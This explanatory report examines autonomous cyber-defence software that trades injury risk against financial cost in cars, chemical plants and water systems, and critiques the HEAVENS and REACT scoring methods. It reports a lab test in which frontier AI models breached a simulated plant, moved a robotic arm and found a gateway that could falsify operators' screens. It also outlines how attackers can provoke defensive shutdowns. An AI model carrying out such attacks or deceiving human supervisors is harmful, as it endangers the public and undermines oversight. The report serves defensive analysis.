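# Autonomous cyber-defence systems that weigh loss of life against financial cost: who should decide and what oversight they need

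## What autonomous cyber-defence systems do and why their choices can cost lives

Autonomous cyber defence is software that detects an attack on a computer system, chooses a response and carries it out without waiting for a person. It grew out of ordinary network security, where the worst outcome is usually lost data or working time. The harm can be physical when the defended computers control equipment, as they do in a car, a chemical plant or a water network, which engineers call cyber-physical systems. In industry and city services, the computers and networks that monitor and control equipment are called operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office IT. Disconnecting a machine from the network for an hour is a nuisance in an office, but on OT it can stop a pump or leave a vessel without cooling, and so can the attack it was meant to stop. An owner (the organisation that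 runs the vehicle fleet, plant or city service) that installs the software therefore also adopts some ranking of injury against money, even if nobody has written it down.

An intrusion detection system monitors for signs of attack and raises an alarm. An intrusion response system then selects an action, such as isolating, resetting or shutting down a component. A false alarm, raised when there is no attack, wastes an analyst's time if a person reviews it first, but can stop a healthy machine if a response system acts on it directly.

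Researchers have put most of their effort into detecting attacks. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) looked at security applications of reinforcement learning, a technique in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and found five times as many in detection as in response. The paper uses HermeticWiper, malware that Russia released the night before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, to show why this imbalance matters. Within hours, engineers had analysed the code and supplied signatures to identify it, but it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later.

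### The AICA design

Much of the thinking about automatic response comes from military research. A NATO project that ran from 2016 to 2020 produced a five-function reference architecture for an Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defence Agent (AICA). *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes the agent as software that runs on the system it defends and handles response and recovery there, usually by itself.

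The agent first collects data from its surroundings and from itself, and compares the current state with patterns it has learned. A match with a bad pattern, such as a compromised computer, triggers planning and action selection. A planner uses a repertoire of responses and a model of their effects to propose one or more plans. An action selector then checks the proposals against the agent's goals and practical constraints, removes steps that do not fit and adds preparatory or precautionary ones. If the software compares an injury with a repair bill, it does so at this step, using only the goals its designers gave it. When there is no time to deliberate, Kott expects the agent to fall back on simple rules that tie a condition to an action, so in the most urgent cases the designers have already done any weighing of lives against cost.

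The collaboration function lets the agent exchange information with other agents or a central command and negotiate a joint plan. The agent may have to work alone, because messages can reveal its presence to the malware. The execution function carries out the chosen steps in order and monitors both the steps and their effects. Any status other than "done" prompts an adjustment. The last function, learning, compares results with goals and uses the difference to update the agent's knowledge. An agent that keeps learning after installation will therefore differ somewhat from the one its owner tested.

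Kott treats all this as a shared vocabulary and expects real implementations to differ a great deal.

### Why its designers want it to act alone

One reason is a shortage of people. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) put the worldwide shortage of security workers at nearly four million, and Kott points out that a self-driving car will rarely have a cyber-defender on board. This is a good reason to automate much security work, but a weaker reason to remove approval from the rare action that could hurt someone, since a plant needs only one qualified supervisor (the person who watches, approves or overrides the defence system) on each shift.

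A second worry is that sophisticated malware may begin by cutting or faking the link between a system and its remote monitoring centre. Staff at the centre then see nothing, or see false signs that all is well, and their instructions may never reach the system. The argument applies most strongly to vehicles and unstaffed pumping stations, because in a staffed chemical plant somebody can still walk to the control panel.

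These systems may also have very little time to act. Kott's example is a criminal who takes control of a car travelling at speed, where the system has to respond within seconds or less. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) write that a defence system on a power grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to keep the failure from spreading. No approval process works at that speed, and Kott doubts that a person could usefully step in during a response at all.

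He also concedes that the agent may break the computer it is defending and that its actions may have harmful consequences for safety. Owners have to balance that risk against the losses that would follow if the agent did nothing. The NATO workshop from which the idea developed was more cautious about dangerous equipment. In its report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) suggested that a person should keep the final say over decisions with lethal implications, or that designers should physically separate the lethal part of a system so that even a rogue agent could not reach it. They had weapons in mind, but physical separation also suits industry, where many plants have a separate safety system that brings the process to a safe state (by depressurising a vessel, for instance) whatever the main controls do.

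### A car, a chemical plant and a city's water

Suppose the software has raised an alarm that is probably right. It can do nothing, isolate the suspect component or shut everything down.

A car is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway, about 30 metres every second, when suspicious messages reach its brakes and steering. If the defence software does nothing and the attack is real, the attacker can brake or swerve, and people in and around the car may die. If the alarm is false, doing nothing causes no harm. Isolating the driver-assistance computer may close the attacker's route, but it also removes lane-keeping and automatic braking, so a driver who may not be paying attention has to take over at once. A full shutdown stops the car, which is safe on the hard shoulder but in the middle lane moves the danger to whoever is driving behind. If one false alarm stops every car in a fleet that runs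 the same software, the owner also loses money.

In a chemical plant, the alarm might concern the controller that cools a heat-producing reaction. Doing nothing risks a runaway reaction, which would endanger the operators first and then the neighbours. Disconnecting the controller blocks further malicious commands, but it does not undo changes the attacker has already made, and the operators have to run the unit by hand with fewer readings. A shutdown through the safety system protects people well, but it ruins the batch and may leave the plant idle for days, and the company bears nearly all of that cost. Halting production can be very expensive. Jaguar Land Rover shut down parts of its network after an attack in 2025 and stopped production for more than a month. The carmaker lost £485m, according to TechRadar's *The ascent of autonomous attacks and the race to contain them*, though that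 figure covers the whole attack and not just the shutdown.

Shutting down may be the reckless choice in a city water system. Suppose an alarm concerns the computers that run the pumps and dose the disinfectant. If the software leaves a real attacker in control, residents may drink badly treated water. If it isolates the dosing controller, crews have to drive out and set the dose by hand; the utility pays them overtime, and a small utility may not have enough crews. If it stops the pumps, homes and hospitals lose supply and fire hydrants lose pressure. Over roughly the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and caused pressure loss and flooding, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). Defence software would also cause pressure loss if it stopped the pumps. Traffic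 signals pose a similar problem, because switching them all off stops the attacker but leaves drivers without signals at every junction.

The choice is therefore not always between lives and money. The chemical plant comes closest to that, because it has a reliable safe state that costs money to enter. In the car and the water system, the drastic response can itself kill, so the software has to compare the risks to different groups of people before it considers money. It also has to consider how likely an alarm is to be right, because a response that makes sense when alarms are nearly always right may do more harm than good when most are false.

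### What is in use in 2026

Automatic response is routine on office networks. Ordinary security tools stop suspicious connections and quarantine suspected malware, and many organisations combine these steps in playbooks, which are fixed lists of if-then instructions. Lazer and colleagues describe how AI assistants such as Microsoft Security Copilot help analysts sort alerts and handle incidents.

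Yazdinejad and colleagues write that rule-based automation, which executes fixed responses, is in current use and that adaptive systems are emerging within tight constraints. They describe systems that choose their own responses without real-time human intervention as largely conceptual or early-stage as of July 2026. On power grids, they write, current practice would typically limit automatic action to network measures such as blocking traffic. Direct changes to physical switching, or to the logic of the relays that protect the grid from electrical faults, need human authorisation.

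Lohn and colleagues concluded in June 2023 that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber-defence system operationally. That finding is now old, and researchers have since moved from small simulations (one leading competition had thirteen computers and 158 possible defensive actions) to more realistic settings. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested agents on a virtualised computer network with an automated attacker and simulated users. The agents had to keep the attacker out while limiting the loss of service from their own defensive measures. Agents trained by reinforcement learning defended the network more efficiently overall than one that followed hand-written rules, and they came closest to the performance of human operators. The agents' defensive measures could interrupt service in that experiment,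 but they could not hurt anyone.

There is less work on physical processes. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a research agent that learned from 14 days of network traffic and uses six packet counts to decide whether to reboot a live industrial process. These counts may well reveal an intrusion, but they do not directly measure the temperature in a vessel or show whether anyone is standing next to it. PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, reports a simulated test in which its researchers used an AI tool to strengthen a water treatment plant against an attack of more than 100 steps. This took three hours, while reconstructing such an attack typically takes weeks. The test covered preparing for an attack, not responding to one in progress.

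Autonomous cyber-defence systems are still normally tested on replicas of networks. According to *COHORT* (2026), defensive agents mostly operate in abstract simulators or execute reactive playbooks. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), funded by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK's defence laboratory, also relies on abstract network simulations. The paper calls for empirical checks of performance, reliability and risk before anyone deploys such agents.

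### The Booz Allen test

The most discussed evidence on speed comes from attacks. On 6 October 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor, published preliminary results from an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that simulated a manufacturing plant. The laboratory had hundreds of IT and operational technology devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. Frontier AI models achieved all eight attack objectives the company set them. In one run a model went from breaching the perimeter to acting inside the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights and moved it. The operators gave the models network boundaries and general directions but no source code or engineering documents, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

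A model found that a single gateway in the SCADA platform, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant, had live connections to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. An attacker could use the gateway to send commands to the controllers and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. A human supervisor who relied on those screens to approve or reject a response would then be acting on false information. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* notes that the model inferred this capability and that the test did not deceive a real operator with false process readings.

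The models' speed was more novel than their methods. They mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, Help Net Security reports, and firewalls and network segmentation slowed them down. In one run, a local setting blocked a remote command to start a motor. Ordinary precautions like these give people more time to respond, which weakens the argument for letting software act alone.

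The test has limits. People approved every exploit and every action with a physical effect. The company did not name the models, and it chose the objectives and the environment itself. Nobody has yet replicated the work independently. The company also has a commercial interest, because its Vellox range includes a product for autonomous remediation, according to Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026). Some independent evidence points the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute ran seven models on two simulated attacks, one of them a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose steadily with the computing power the models could use during the attempt.

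It is unclear how much autonomy the 16 minutes would justify. In separate research for a Vellox product, Booz Allen found that a traditional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to an incident commander's approval, while the simulated attacker took over the whole network domain in six. A 45-minute approval chain is clearly too slow, but a supervisor on shift with the authority to act might well respond within 16 minutes. Both attack times are also much longer than the seconds or milliseconds used to justify full autonomy in cars and power grids.

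## Estimating the harm an attack would do and the harm the response would do

An owner needs to forecast what will happen with and without each response the software might make. Both forecasts should cover deaths, injuries and money, including losses to neighbours, patients or customers. The difference between them is the estimated effect of the response. A £1m shutdown is cheap if it prevents an attack that would have closed the plant for a month, but if there was no attack, the owner has lost the money for no benefit.

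The harm an attack would do if left alone is usually harder to forecast than the harm the response would do. When a defence works, nobody learns what the attack would have done, and too few attacks on industrial equipment have succeeded for anyone to estimate a death rate. Hospitals offer better evidence because criminals attack them often and they record every death.

### Deaths during hospital ransomware attacks

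Ransomware locks an organisation out of its own systems until it pays. In the working paper *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay matched 74 ransomware attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. They studied patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. Such patients tend to be sicker than those who have just gone home, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the attack's effect. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at other hospitals in the state, excluding close neighbours, and attributed only the extra difference to the attack. They then repeated the analysis using hospitals attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group.

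In-hospital deaths rose by 0.77 percentage points in the first analysis, a relative increase of 20.7% that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P=0.07). In the second, they rose by 1.2 points, or 36%. The two estimates amount to roughly one extra death for every 80 to 130 patients in the hospital. The increase was larger, at 1.3 to 1.9 points, in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. The final version of the study, published in an economics journal (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), gives a rise of 34–38%, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

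Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* that the published study estimates the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients, or about one a month. The working paper's data cover 74 attacks, so this is about one death per attack, not counting anyone with other insurance. The working paper estimates that the average hospital lost about $1.5m in revenue, excluding investigation and legal fees. Having figures for both deaths and financial losses from the same kind of attack is unusual.

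McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some attacks may have brought forward deaths that would have happened soon anyway. The study also cannot separate the effects of the attack from those of the hospital's response. Staff may disconnect computers or send ambulances elsewhere as a protective measure, and any patient who dies as a result appears in the same count. An owner who used the 34–38% figure to estimate the harm of doing nothing would therefore include some harm caused by the response.

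An attack on one hospital can also harm patients at others nearby. One attack on four facilities raised visits to nearby emergency departments by 15%, according to *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024). Straw and colleagues cite a study of cardiac arrests at hospitals next to an attacked one, in which survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in overall deaths at neighbouring hospitals. Both results could be right, because cardiac arrests make up a small share of admissions and a delay of a few minutes harms those patients far more than most.

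The evidence from Britain is more mixed. WannaCry, ransomware that spread worldwide in May 2017, infected 34 hospital trusts in England. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found 6% fewer admissions at infected trusts that week and £5.9m of lost activity, but no difference in deaths in accident and emergency departments. The margin of error was 0.1 deaths per trust per day either way, or roughly 20 deaths across the infected trusts over the week, so the finding is weak evidence that nobody died. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports that trusts disrupted by WannaCry had a higher mortality index for 2017. But one week of disruption can hardly change a full year's index much, and those trusts may already have had older equipment and other problems.

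Deaths are only part of the harm. A 2024 attack on a British pathology supplier led to 170 reported incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death, according to Straw and colleagues. Their review found 316 separate harms in 59 studies and in accounts posted on Reddit. They did not pool the results because the studies measured different things. The review is more useful as a checklist of harms than for estimating how often they occur. It includes failed fetal monitors, lost radiotherapy records and doors that staff could not open in an emergency. An owner who listed only the obvious dangers would probably miss several of these.

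### The Triton attack

The best-known attack on industrial safety equipment, in 2017, killed nobody. Attackers used malware called Triton to try to reprogram the safety system's controllers at a Saudi petrochemical refinery. Disabling that system can let a dangerous condition continue. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the controllers' code failed an internal check, and the safety system then halted the process. The US Justice Department reports two automatic emergency shutdowns and says the attackers had gained the ability to damage the refinery and injure anyone nearby.

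The safety system triggered the shutdown by following a fixed rule when an internal check failed. Unlike the systems this report is about, it did not identify an intruder or compare possible responses. The support team for the safety system did not at first recognise the failures as an attack, and the company called in security specialists only after repeated failures. The refinery lost production during the shutdown and the investigation, but that loss seems small compared with the harm the attackers could have done.

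How small depends on how many people a successful attack would have killed, which nobody knows. Engineers normally estimate such risks with a layers-of-protection analysis, which Jeffries and colleagues recommend. They multiply how often something goes wrong by the chance that each barrier fails. In an invented example, pressure in a vessel rises too high once in ten years, the operator misses it one time in ten, and the safety system and a mechanical relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. The vessel then ruptures about once in a million years.

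Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities works only if they fail independently, and an attacker can make several fail together. Someone who controls the process can raise the pressure at will, falsify the operator's screen and disable the safety system. Only the relief valve then remains, and each attack has a one in a hundred chance of causing a rupture. Mechanical barriers like this valve are so valuable here because malware cannot reprogram them. An owner who copies the accident figure from an existing safety study into the software will badly underestimate the harm of doing nothing.

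### What protective action has cost

The Colonial Pipeline shutdown is the standard example of a harmful response that people chose. In May 2021 criminals put ransomware on the business network of Colonial, whose pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Joseph Blount, its chief executive, later told the Senate that an employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. and that a supervisor ordered the pipeline shut down. By 6:10 a.m. all 5,500 miles had stopped. The line stayed closed for five days and drivers queued for petrol. Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls, so most of the public disruption came from the response. Stopping the pipeline was still a reasonable choice, because the supervisor could not have known at the time how far the attackers had got.

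The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown of 2025 was also a human decision. The £485m loss mentioned earlier was the carmaker's own. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the cost of major incidents, put the loss to the whole UK economy at about £1.9bn, including losses at suppliers and dealers. An owner that counted only its own losses would have missed much of that. Both figures cover the whole attack, not just the shutdown.

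WannaCry is clearer evidence that precautions can cause harm. Besides the 34 infected trusts, Ghafur and colleagues count another 46 uninfected trusts that reported disruption, either because they took preventive action or shared systems with an infected trust. In 2026 the US health systems AnMed and JPS Health both switched to manual procedures and diverted patients during cyber incidents, according to HFMA's *Hospital cyberattacks underscore growing financial and operational risks*. Diverting patients is a human decision that exchanges a risk inside the hospital for a longer ambulance journey.

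Security measures may also do harm slowly. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019), in *Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality*, compared hospitals that had tightened security after a data breach with others, in a sample of 3,025 US hospitals. In the three years after a breach, the time until a patient received an electrocardiogram rose by as much as 2.7 minutes and the heart-attack death rate by as much as 0.36 percentage points, according to TMLT's *Study shows increased cyber security can affect patient outcomes*. An extra login screen could plausibly delay a nurse by that long. But Chen, Chou and Peng (2025), in *Impacts of Hospital Data Breach on Healthcare Quality*, found that the heart-attack death rate fell by one percentage point after breaches in Florida, perhaps because hospitals bought better systems. Their study covered only 12 hospitals, though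 it used nearly 1.3 million patient records. It is unclear whether hospitals' responses to breaches raise or lower deaths, and both studies are only analogies for software that acts during an attack.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is also an analogy, because there was no attack and the software did not choose a response. People at CrowdStrike, a US security company, decided to release an update, which software then distributed to customers. The update was faulty and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance analytics firm, estimated the direct loss to the largest US companies at $5.4bn. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the machines by hand. Defence software runs with deep access on many machines, so the same mistake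 can reach all of them before anyone notices, a risk that an estimate for one plant or one car leaves out.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then chose to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and causing serious injuries. Investigators hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was designed to clear the road. No hacker was involved, so this is again an analogy, but it is the closest one to the motorway example in the previous section. Designers would normally consider pulling over the safe choice, but here it was dangerous because the software had not detected that a person was under the car.

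None of these cases involved autonomous cyber-defence software choosing a harmful response to an attack. Such software is still rare on physical equipment, so the absence of injuries is little evidence of how safe it would be. For now, owners have to estimate the harm from their own engineering studies and use these incidents to check for anything they missed.

### How often the alarm is right

Good estimates of both harms are not enough, because the software's only evidence of an attack is an alarm, and most alarms may be false even when the detector is very accurate.

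This example uses invented figures. A detector checks a plant every 30 seconds, or about 1.05 million times a year, and raises a false alarm once in every 100,000 checks. The plant suffers one real attack a year, which the detector always catches. The owner should therefore expect about 10.5 false alarms and one real one each year. If every alarm triggered a shutdown, about ten in every eleven shutdowns would be unnecessary, despite the low false-alarm rate.

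The general formula is the number of attacks detected divided by that number plus the false alarms. Changing only the error rate gives these results:

| False alarms per check | False alarms a year | All alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,051 | 1,052 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 105 | 106 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.05 | 2.05 | 49% |
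| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 1.1 | 90% |

One real attack a year is high for most plants. If attacks come once in ten years, the 9% falls to about 0.9%. In practice, alarms also arrive less evenly than in the table, because a faulty sensor can set off hundreds of checks in a row. Kott and colleagues note that most intrusion detection matches known attack signatures, a method prone to false alarms. They also expect autonomous agents to introduce new kinds of error, which an owner could not put in the table beforehand.

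The figures for harm are also invented. Each shutdown costs £200,000 and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing someone, since stopping and restarting a chemical process is riskier than running it steadily. An attack with no response costs £5m and has a 1-in-100 chance of killing someone, the same as when only the relief valve was left. The example also assumes that a shutdown prevents all the harm from the attack.

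With 11.5 alarms a year, shutting down every time costs £2.3m and carries about a 0.1% annual risk of a death. Doing nothing costs £5m and carries a 1% risk, so shutting down is better on both counts. If the false-alarm rate is ten times as high, the plant shuts down 106 times a year, at a cost of £21m and an annual risk of a death slightly above 1%, both worse than doing nothing. Saving lives and saving money conflict only between about 25 and 100 alarms a year, where shutting down still reduces the risk of death but costs more than the attack would. The owner needs a rule for weighing lives against money in that range. At other alarm rates, a better detector or a less disruptive response would do more good than debating the rule.

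A larger fleet will also have more false alarms. If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day with a detector that makes one error in 100,000 checks, the fleet will have about 12 false alarms a day. Stopping a car in a motorway lane for each of them would soon hurt someone.

The attack forecast is the weakest part of the estimate, because an attack's cost depends heavily on how long recovery takes. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes in the trade magazine POWER that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an incident and recover from it. His company sells industrial security, so he has a commercial interest in this claim. But if he is even roughly right, an estimate of £5m for the attack's cost is far too low for many sites, which strengthens the case for acting on a doubtful alarm.

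### Provoking the defence into doing the damage

False alarms can be accidental, but an attacker can also cause one on purpose. If a defence shuts down a service when it detects certain signs, anyone who can produce those signs can shut down the service.

The simplest version of this attack works on ordinary networks. Many defence systems block a computer that appears to be sending malicious traffic. On some networks, an attacker can forge the sender's address on hostile messages so that the system blocks a machine the owner depends on. In a water utility, that might be the computer that sends instructions to the pumps. The attacker doesn't need to break into that computer, and the block will appear in the logs as normal operation.

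An attack on a physical process would take a little more preparation. The attacker first gets a foothold from which to send messages, then learns what triggers the response, perhaps by buying the same product and testing it. A clumsy intrusion is then enough to cause a shutdown, and the attacker repeats it each time the owner restarts the plant. After several shutdowns, the owner may raise the alarm threshold or switch off the automatic response, and the attacker can then begin the intended intrusion.

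The Triton attack on a refinery shows that attackers can cause a shutdown by setting off a plant's safety system. A mistake in the malware triggered the system, and its manufacturer thought the attackers probably did not want a shutdown, according to Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*. Attackers who did want one would have needed much less skill, since a botched attempt was enough. Even so, once someone has tampered with a safety system, stopping the plant is usually right, even if the attacker wants it to stop.

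A more accurate detector does not solve the problem, because there really is an attacker and the alarm is correct. The alarm would count as a success in the false-alarm table. The mistake is to assume that the response works against the attacker's aim. Owners therefore need to estimate how much harm each response would do if an enemy could trigger it at will.

A response that an attacker provokes will often do more harm than the average past shutdown, because the attacker picks the moment. A false alarm stops a city's water pumps on a random night, when most people are asleep and the tanks may be full, but an attacker can wait for a large fire. False alarms in a fleet of cars may stop a dozen a day in different places, whereas a provoked response could stop every car at rush hour. If an attacker could set off a response repeatedly, the estimate of its harm should assume the worst plausible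 time and the largest number of machines that could respond together. By that estimate, blocking one suspicious connection would still do little harm, but stopping the pumps could be as dangerous as many of the attacks it is meant to prevent.

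## How the software scores harm and cost and picks a response

Defence software can use an estimate of deaths or losses only after somebody has turned it into numbers. It may then add up weighted scores, act when a probability passes a threshold, or follow a list of prohibited actions. Two research prototypes, REACT for cars and a system for water tanks from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, are described in enough published detail for an outsider to check the arithmetic. Neither controlled a real vehicle or plant in its published tests.

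### HEAVENS, the scoring method behind the car system

REACT takes its scores from HEAVENS, a method engineers use during vehicle design to decide how much protection each part needs. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Automotive Embedded Systems* (Islam, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2016) sets out the method, and *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) reports that several companies now use it.

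Engineers grade what an attack could do in four categories: safety, financial, operational, and privacy and legislation. Each grade is worth 0, 1, 10 or 100 points. The method multiplies the safety and financial points by 10 and adds everything up:

Impact = 10 × (safety + financial) + operational + privacy

A fatal injury and a loss that threatens a company's existence therefore both score 1,000. Islam and colleagues gave these two categories the same extra weight because "vehicle occupants may not survive or organisations may go bankrupt". The table shows the grades for safety and money, with the points REACT later gave them.

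| Grade | Safety | Financial | HEAVENS points | REACT points |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | No injury | No appreciable loss | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Light or moderate injuries | Tolerable loss | 10 | 1 |
| Medium | Severe injuries, survival probable | Substantial loss, but the organisation survives | 100 | 10 |
| High | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Loss threatens the organisation's existence | 1,000 | 100 |

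The safety grades measure how badly someone is hurt, not how many people, so a crash that kills one person scores the same as one that kills ten. The financial grades depend on who bears the loss. Islam and colleagues note that €100,000 may be trivial to a large company, while €10,000 may threaten a small one. At a very small firm, a €10,000 loss could therefore score as much as a death.

Operational losses can also score as high as injuries. A vehicle that will not drive scores 100, the same as a severe injury that the victim will probably survive. In the paper's worked example, someone tampers with a truck's speed limiter. Nobody is hurt, but the truck may be out of service and its owner may be fined. The total score is 120, which falls in the same "high" band (100 to 999) as the severe injury.

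This crudeness does little damage at the design stage, where the score only determines how much protection a part should get. A part whose failure could kill someone or ruin the company deserves the most protection either way, so nobody has to choose between the two harms. Software that picks a response during an attack may have to allow one harm to prevent the other, and the points then determine how much financial loss it treats as equal to loss of life.

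The 2021 revision changed how the score is calculated but still weighted financial loss the same as safety. It mainly counts losses to the road user, whereas the original focused on the manufacturer. It also divides the total by the maximum possible score, so that engineers can add categories without changing the rating thresholds. Lautenbach and colleagues give an example that adds the fleet owner's financial loss as a category with a weight of 10, the same as safety. A fatal injury with no other harm then scores 1,000 out of a possible 2,300, or 0.43, which is below the 0.45 threshold for the top rating, "severe". With the original four categories, the same death would have scored 1,000 out of 2,200 and just reached that rating. Adding the owner's financial loss therefore lowers the rating of a death, and an auditor would be unlikely to notice this without doing the division.

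Carmakers do not have to add together their ratings for different kinds of harm. ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard, requires separate ratings for safety, financial, operational and privacy harm but does not specify how they relate, according to an extract published by TH Nürnberg, a German university. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) uses the highest risk in any category as the overall risk. Under this method, several small losses cannot add up to outrank a death, but a severe privacy breach gets the same rating as a fatal crash if the two attacks are equally feasible.

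### How REACT chooses a response

*REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) adapted HEAVENS for software inside the car. Carmakers are setting up remote security centres where experts study attacks across a fleet, but the EU's cybersecurity agency has warned that responding to a serious attack could take days or weeks. Connected cars exchange safety messages in cycles of about 100 milliseconds, according to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), so a false message reaches the driver-assistance system before a person can read the alarm.

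REACT starts from an alarm that gives the attack's source, its target and its result, such as altered behaviour or a component that has stopped working. The software draws up a list of suitable responses from a catalogue of 33, which runs from extra logging to restarting a component, isolating it or putting the system into safe mode. It then scores the attack:

Impact = wS × safety + wF × financial + wO × operational + wP × privacy + wE × environment

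Each w is a weight. The environment score reflects conditions at the time of the attack. In the prototype it depends only on speed, and is 0 below 30 km/h, 1 from 30 to just under 50 km/h, 10 from 50 to just under 75 km/h, and 100 at 75 km/h or above.

All the categories now use the same scale of 0, 1, 10 and 100. Hamad and colleagues changed the scale because they thought HEAVENS overemphasised safety and money, and that safety and operation matter more than money and privacy in most car functions. The new scale removes the extra weight on both money and safety, so a death now counts the same as a serious privacy breach unless somebody sets the weights differently. The paper leaves the initial scores and weights to "security experts", who may know much more about malware than about injuries. In the prototype, every weight is either one or zero.

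In an invented example, an attack on a delivery van could cause a severe but survivable injury (10 points) and a loss that would bankrupt the owner (100 points). One response would prevent the injury and another the loss, and REACT may carry out only one at a time. With every weight set to one, the benefits are 10 and 100, so the software prevents the loss and leaves the person at risk. It would protect the person only if the safety weight were more than ten times the financial weight, or more than a hundred times for a light injury. HEAVENS would rank the two harms in the same order, because it multiplies both by ten.

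Hamad and colleagues compared several ways to make the final choice of response. They rejected game theory, which models the attacker as an opponent, because it needs too much computing power for a car, and machine learning because its choices are too uncertain. They tested three simpler methods.

The first method is a weighted sum that ranks responses by benefit and cost relative to the other responses available. Suppose one response has a benefit of 100 and a cost of 100, and another has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1. The method divides each benefit by the highest benefit, and the lowest cost by each cost. With equal weights, the first response scores 0.505 and the second 0.55, so the method picks the milder one. The calculation leaves out the attack's impact, so the ranking would be the same whether the attack was trivial or deadly. The researchers added a limit based on impact, but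 the method still sometimes picked a response that cost more than the attack. They concluded that it was unsuitable for a fully automatic system.

The other two methods use linear programming, a technique for finding the best option within fixed limits. Here, the response must cost less than the attack's impact, and the software must choose exactly one response. The calculation amounts to discarding every response that costs too much, then choosing the remaining one with the lowest cost or the highest benefit, depending on the method. The lowest-cost version ignores whether the response works, so Hamad and colleagues recommend it only for follow-up steps such as notifying the manufacturer. They prefer the highest-benefit version for the first response.

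That version ignores cost once a response meets the limit. If the impact is 210, a response with a benefit of 101 and a cost of 100 beats one with a benefit of 100 and no cost. Subtracting cost from benefit would avoid this, though someone would still have to decide what the cost includes.

### The injury missing from the cost of a response

REACT works out what a response costs from only two scores:

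Cost = wA × loss of availability + wPerf × loss of performance

Availability means whether a component still works, and performance means how well it works. The formula has no term for injury. Safety appears in the benefit formula, but only as harm that the response prevents, and its score can't go below zero. If stopping a car in the middle lane might kill the driver behind, the experts have nowhere to enter that risk. They could use a high availability score as a rough substitute, since a car that loses its automatic braking has lost an important function, but that score would be the same in a car park as on a motorway.

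Speed makes this worse, because it raises the impact of the attack and leaves the cost of the response unchanged. In one of the paper's test cases, the impact is 120 points when the car is stationary and 220 at 100 km/h. With weights of one, the most disruptive response has a cost of 200, so REACT would forbid it in a stationary car and allow it at 100 km/h, where a sudden loss of function is far more dangerous.

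REACT also checks preconditions before it acts, and these could in principle fill the gap. A precondition is a statement that must be true, so a designer could write "speed is below 30 km/h" or "the car is on the hard shoulder". The paper uses preconditions only to test whether a response is feasible. In its example, the software has to reject a response that switches to a second sensor if the car doesn't have one. If a response fails the check, the software tries the next best one. The check does not screen out feasible responses that would hurt somebody.

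The software ranks "no action" last, as a fallback for when it has no other options. The designers gave it no benefit and a cost close to the attack's impact. This ranking makes sense only if every alarm is right. The paper assumes this, treating the detector as a trusted component that reliably finds intrusions and requires no handling of false alarms. With the detectors described in the previous section, most alarms could be false, in which case doing nothing would often be the best choice.

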